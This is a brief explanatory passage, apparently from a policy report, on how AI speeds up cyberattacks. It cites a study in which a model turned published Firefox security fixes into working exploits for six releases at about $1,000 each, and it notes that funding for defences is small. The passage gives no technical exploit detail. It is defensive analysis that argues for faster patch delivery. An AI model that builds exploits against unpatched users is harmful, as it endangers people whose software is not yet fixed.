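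Finding a weakness protects people only once they receive the fix. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model identified the underlying weaknesses and produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Software companies can respond by shortening the time between publishing a fix and installing it on people's computers.

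Many other defences will take longer to build, and Bengio and colleagues found little evidence about how well they work against attackers who use AI. Funding for them is also small compared with spending on AI. AISI's grants for protecting society's systems total up to £4 million, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024.
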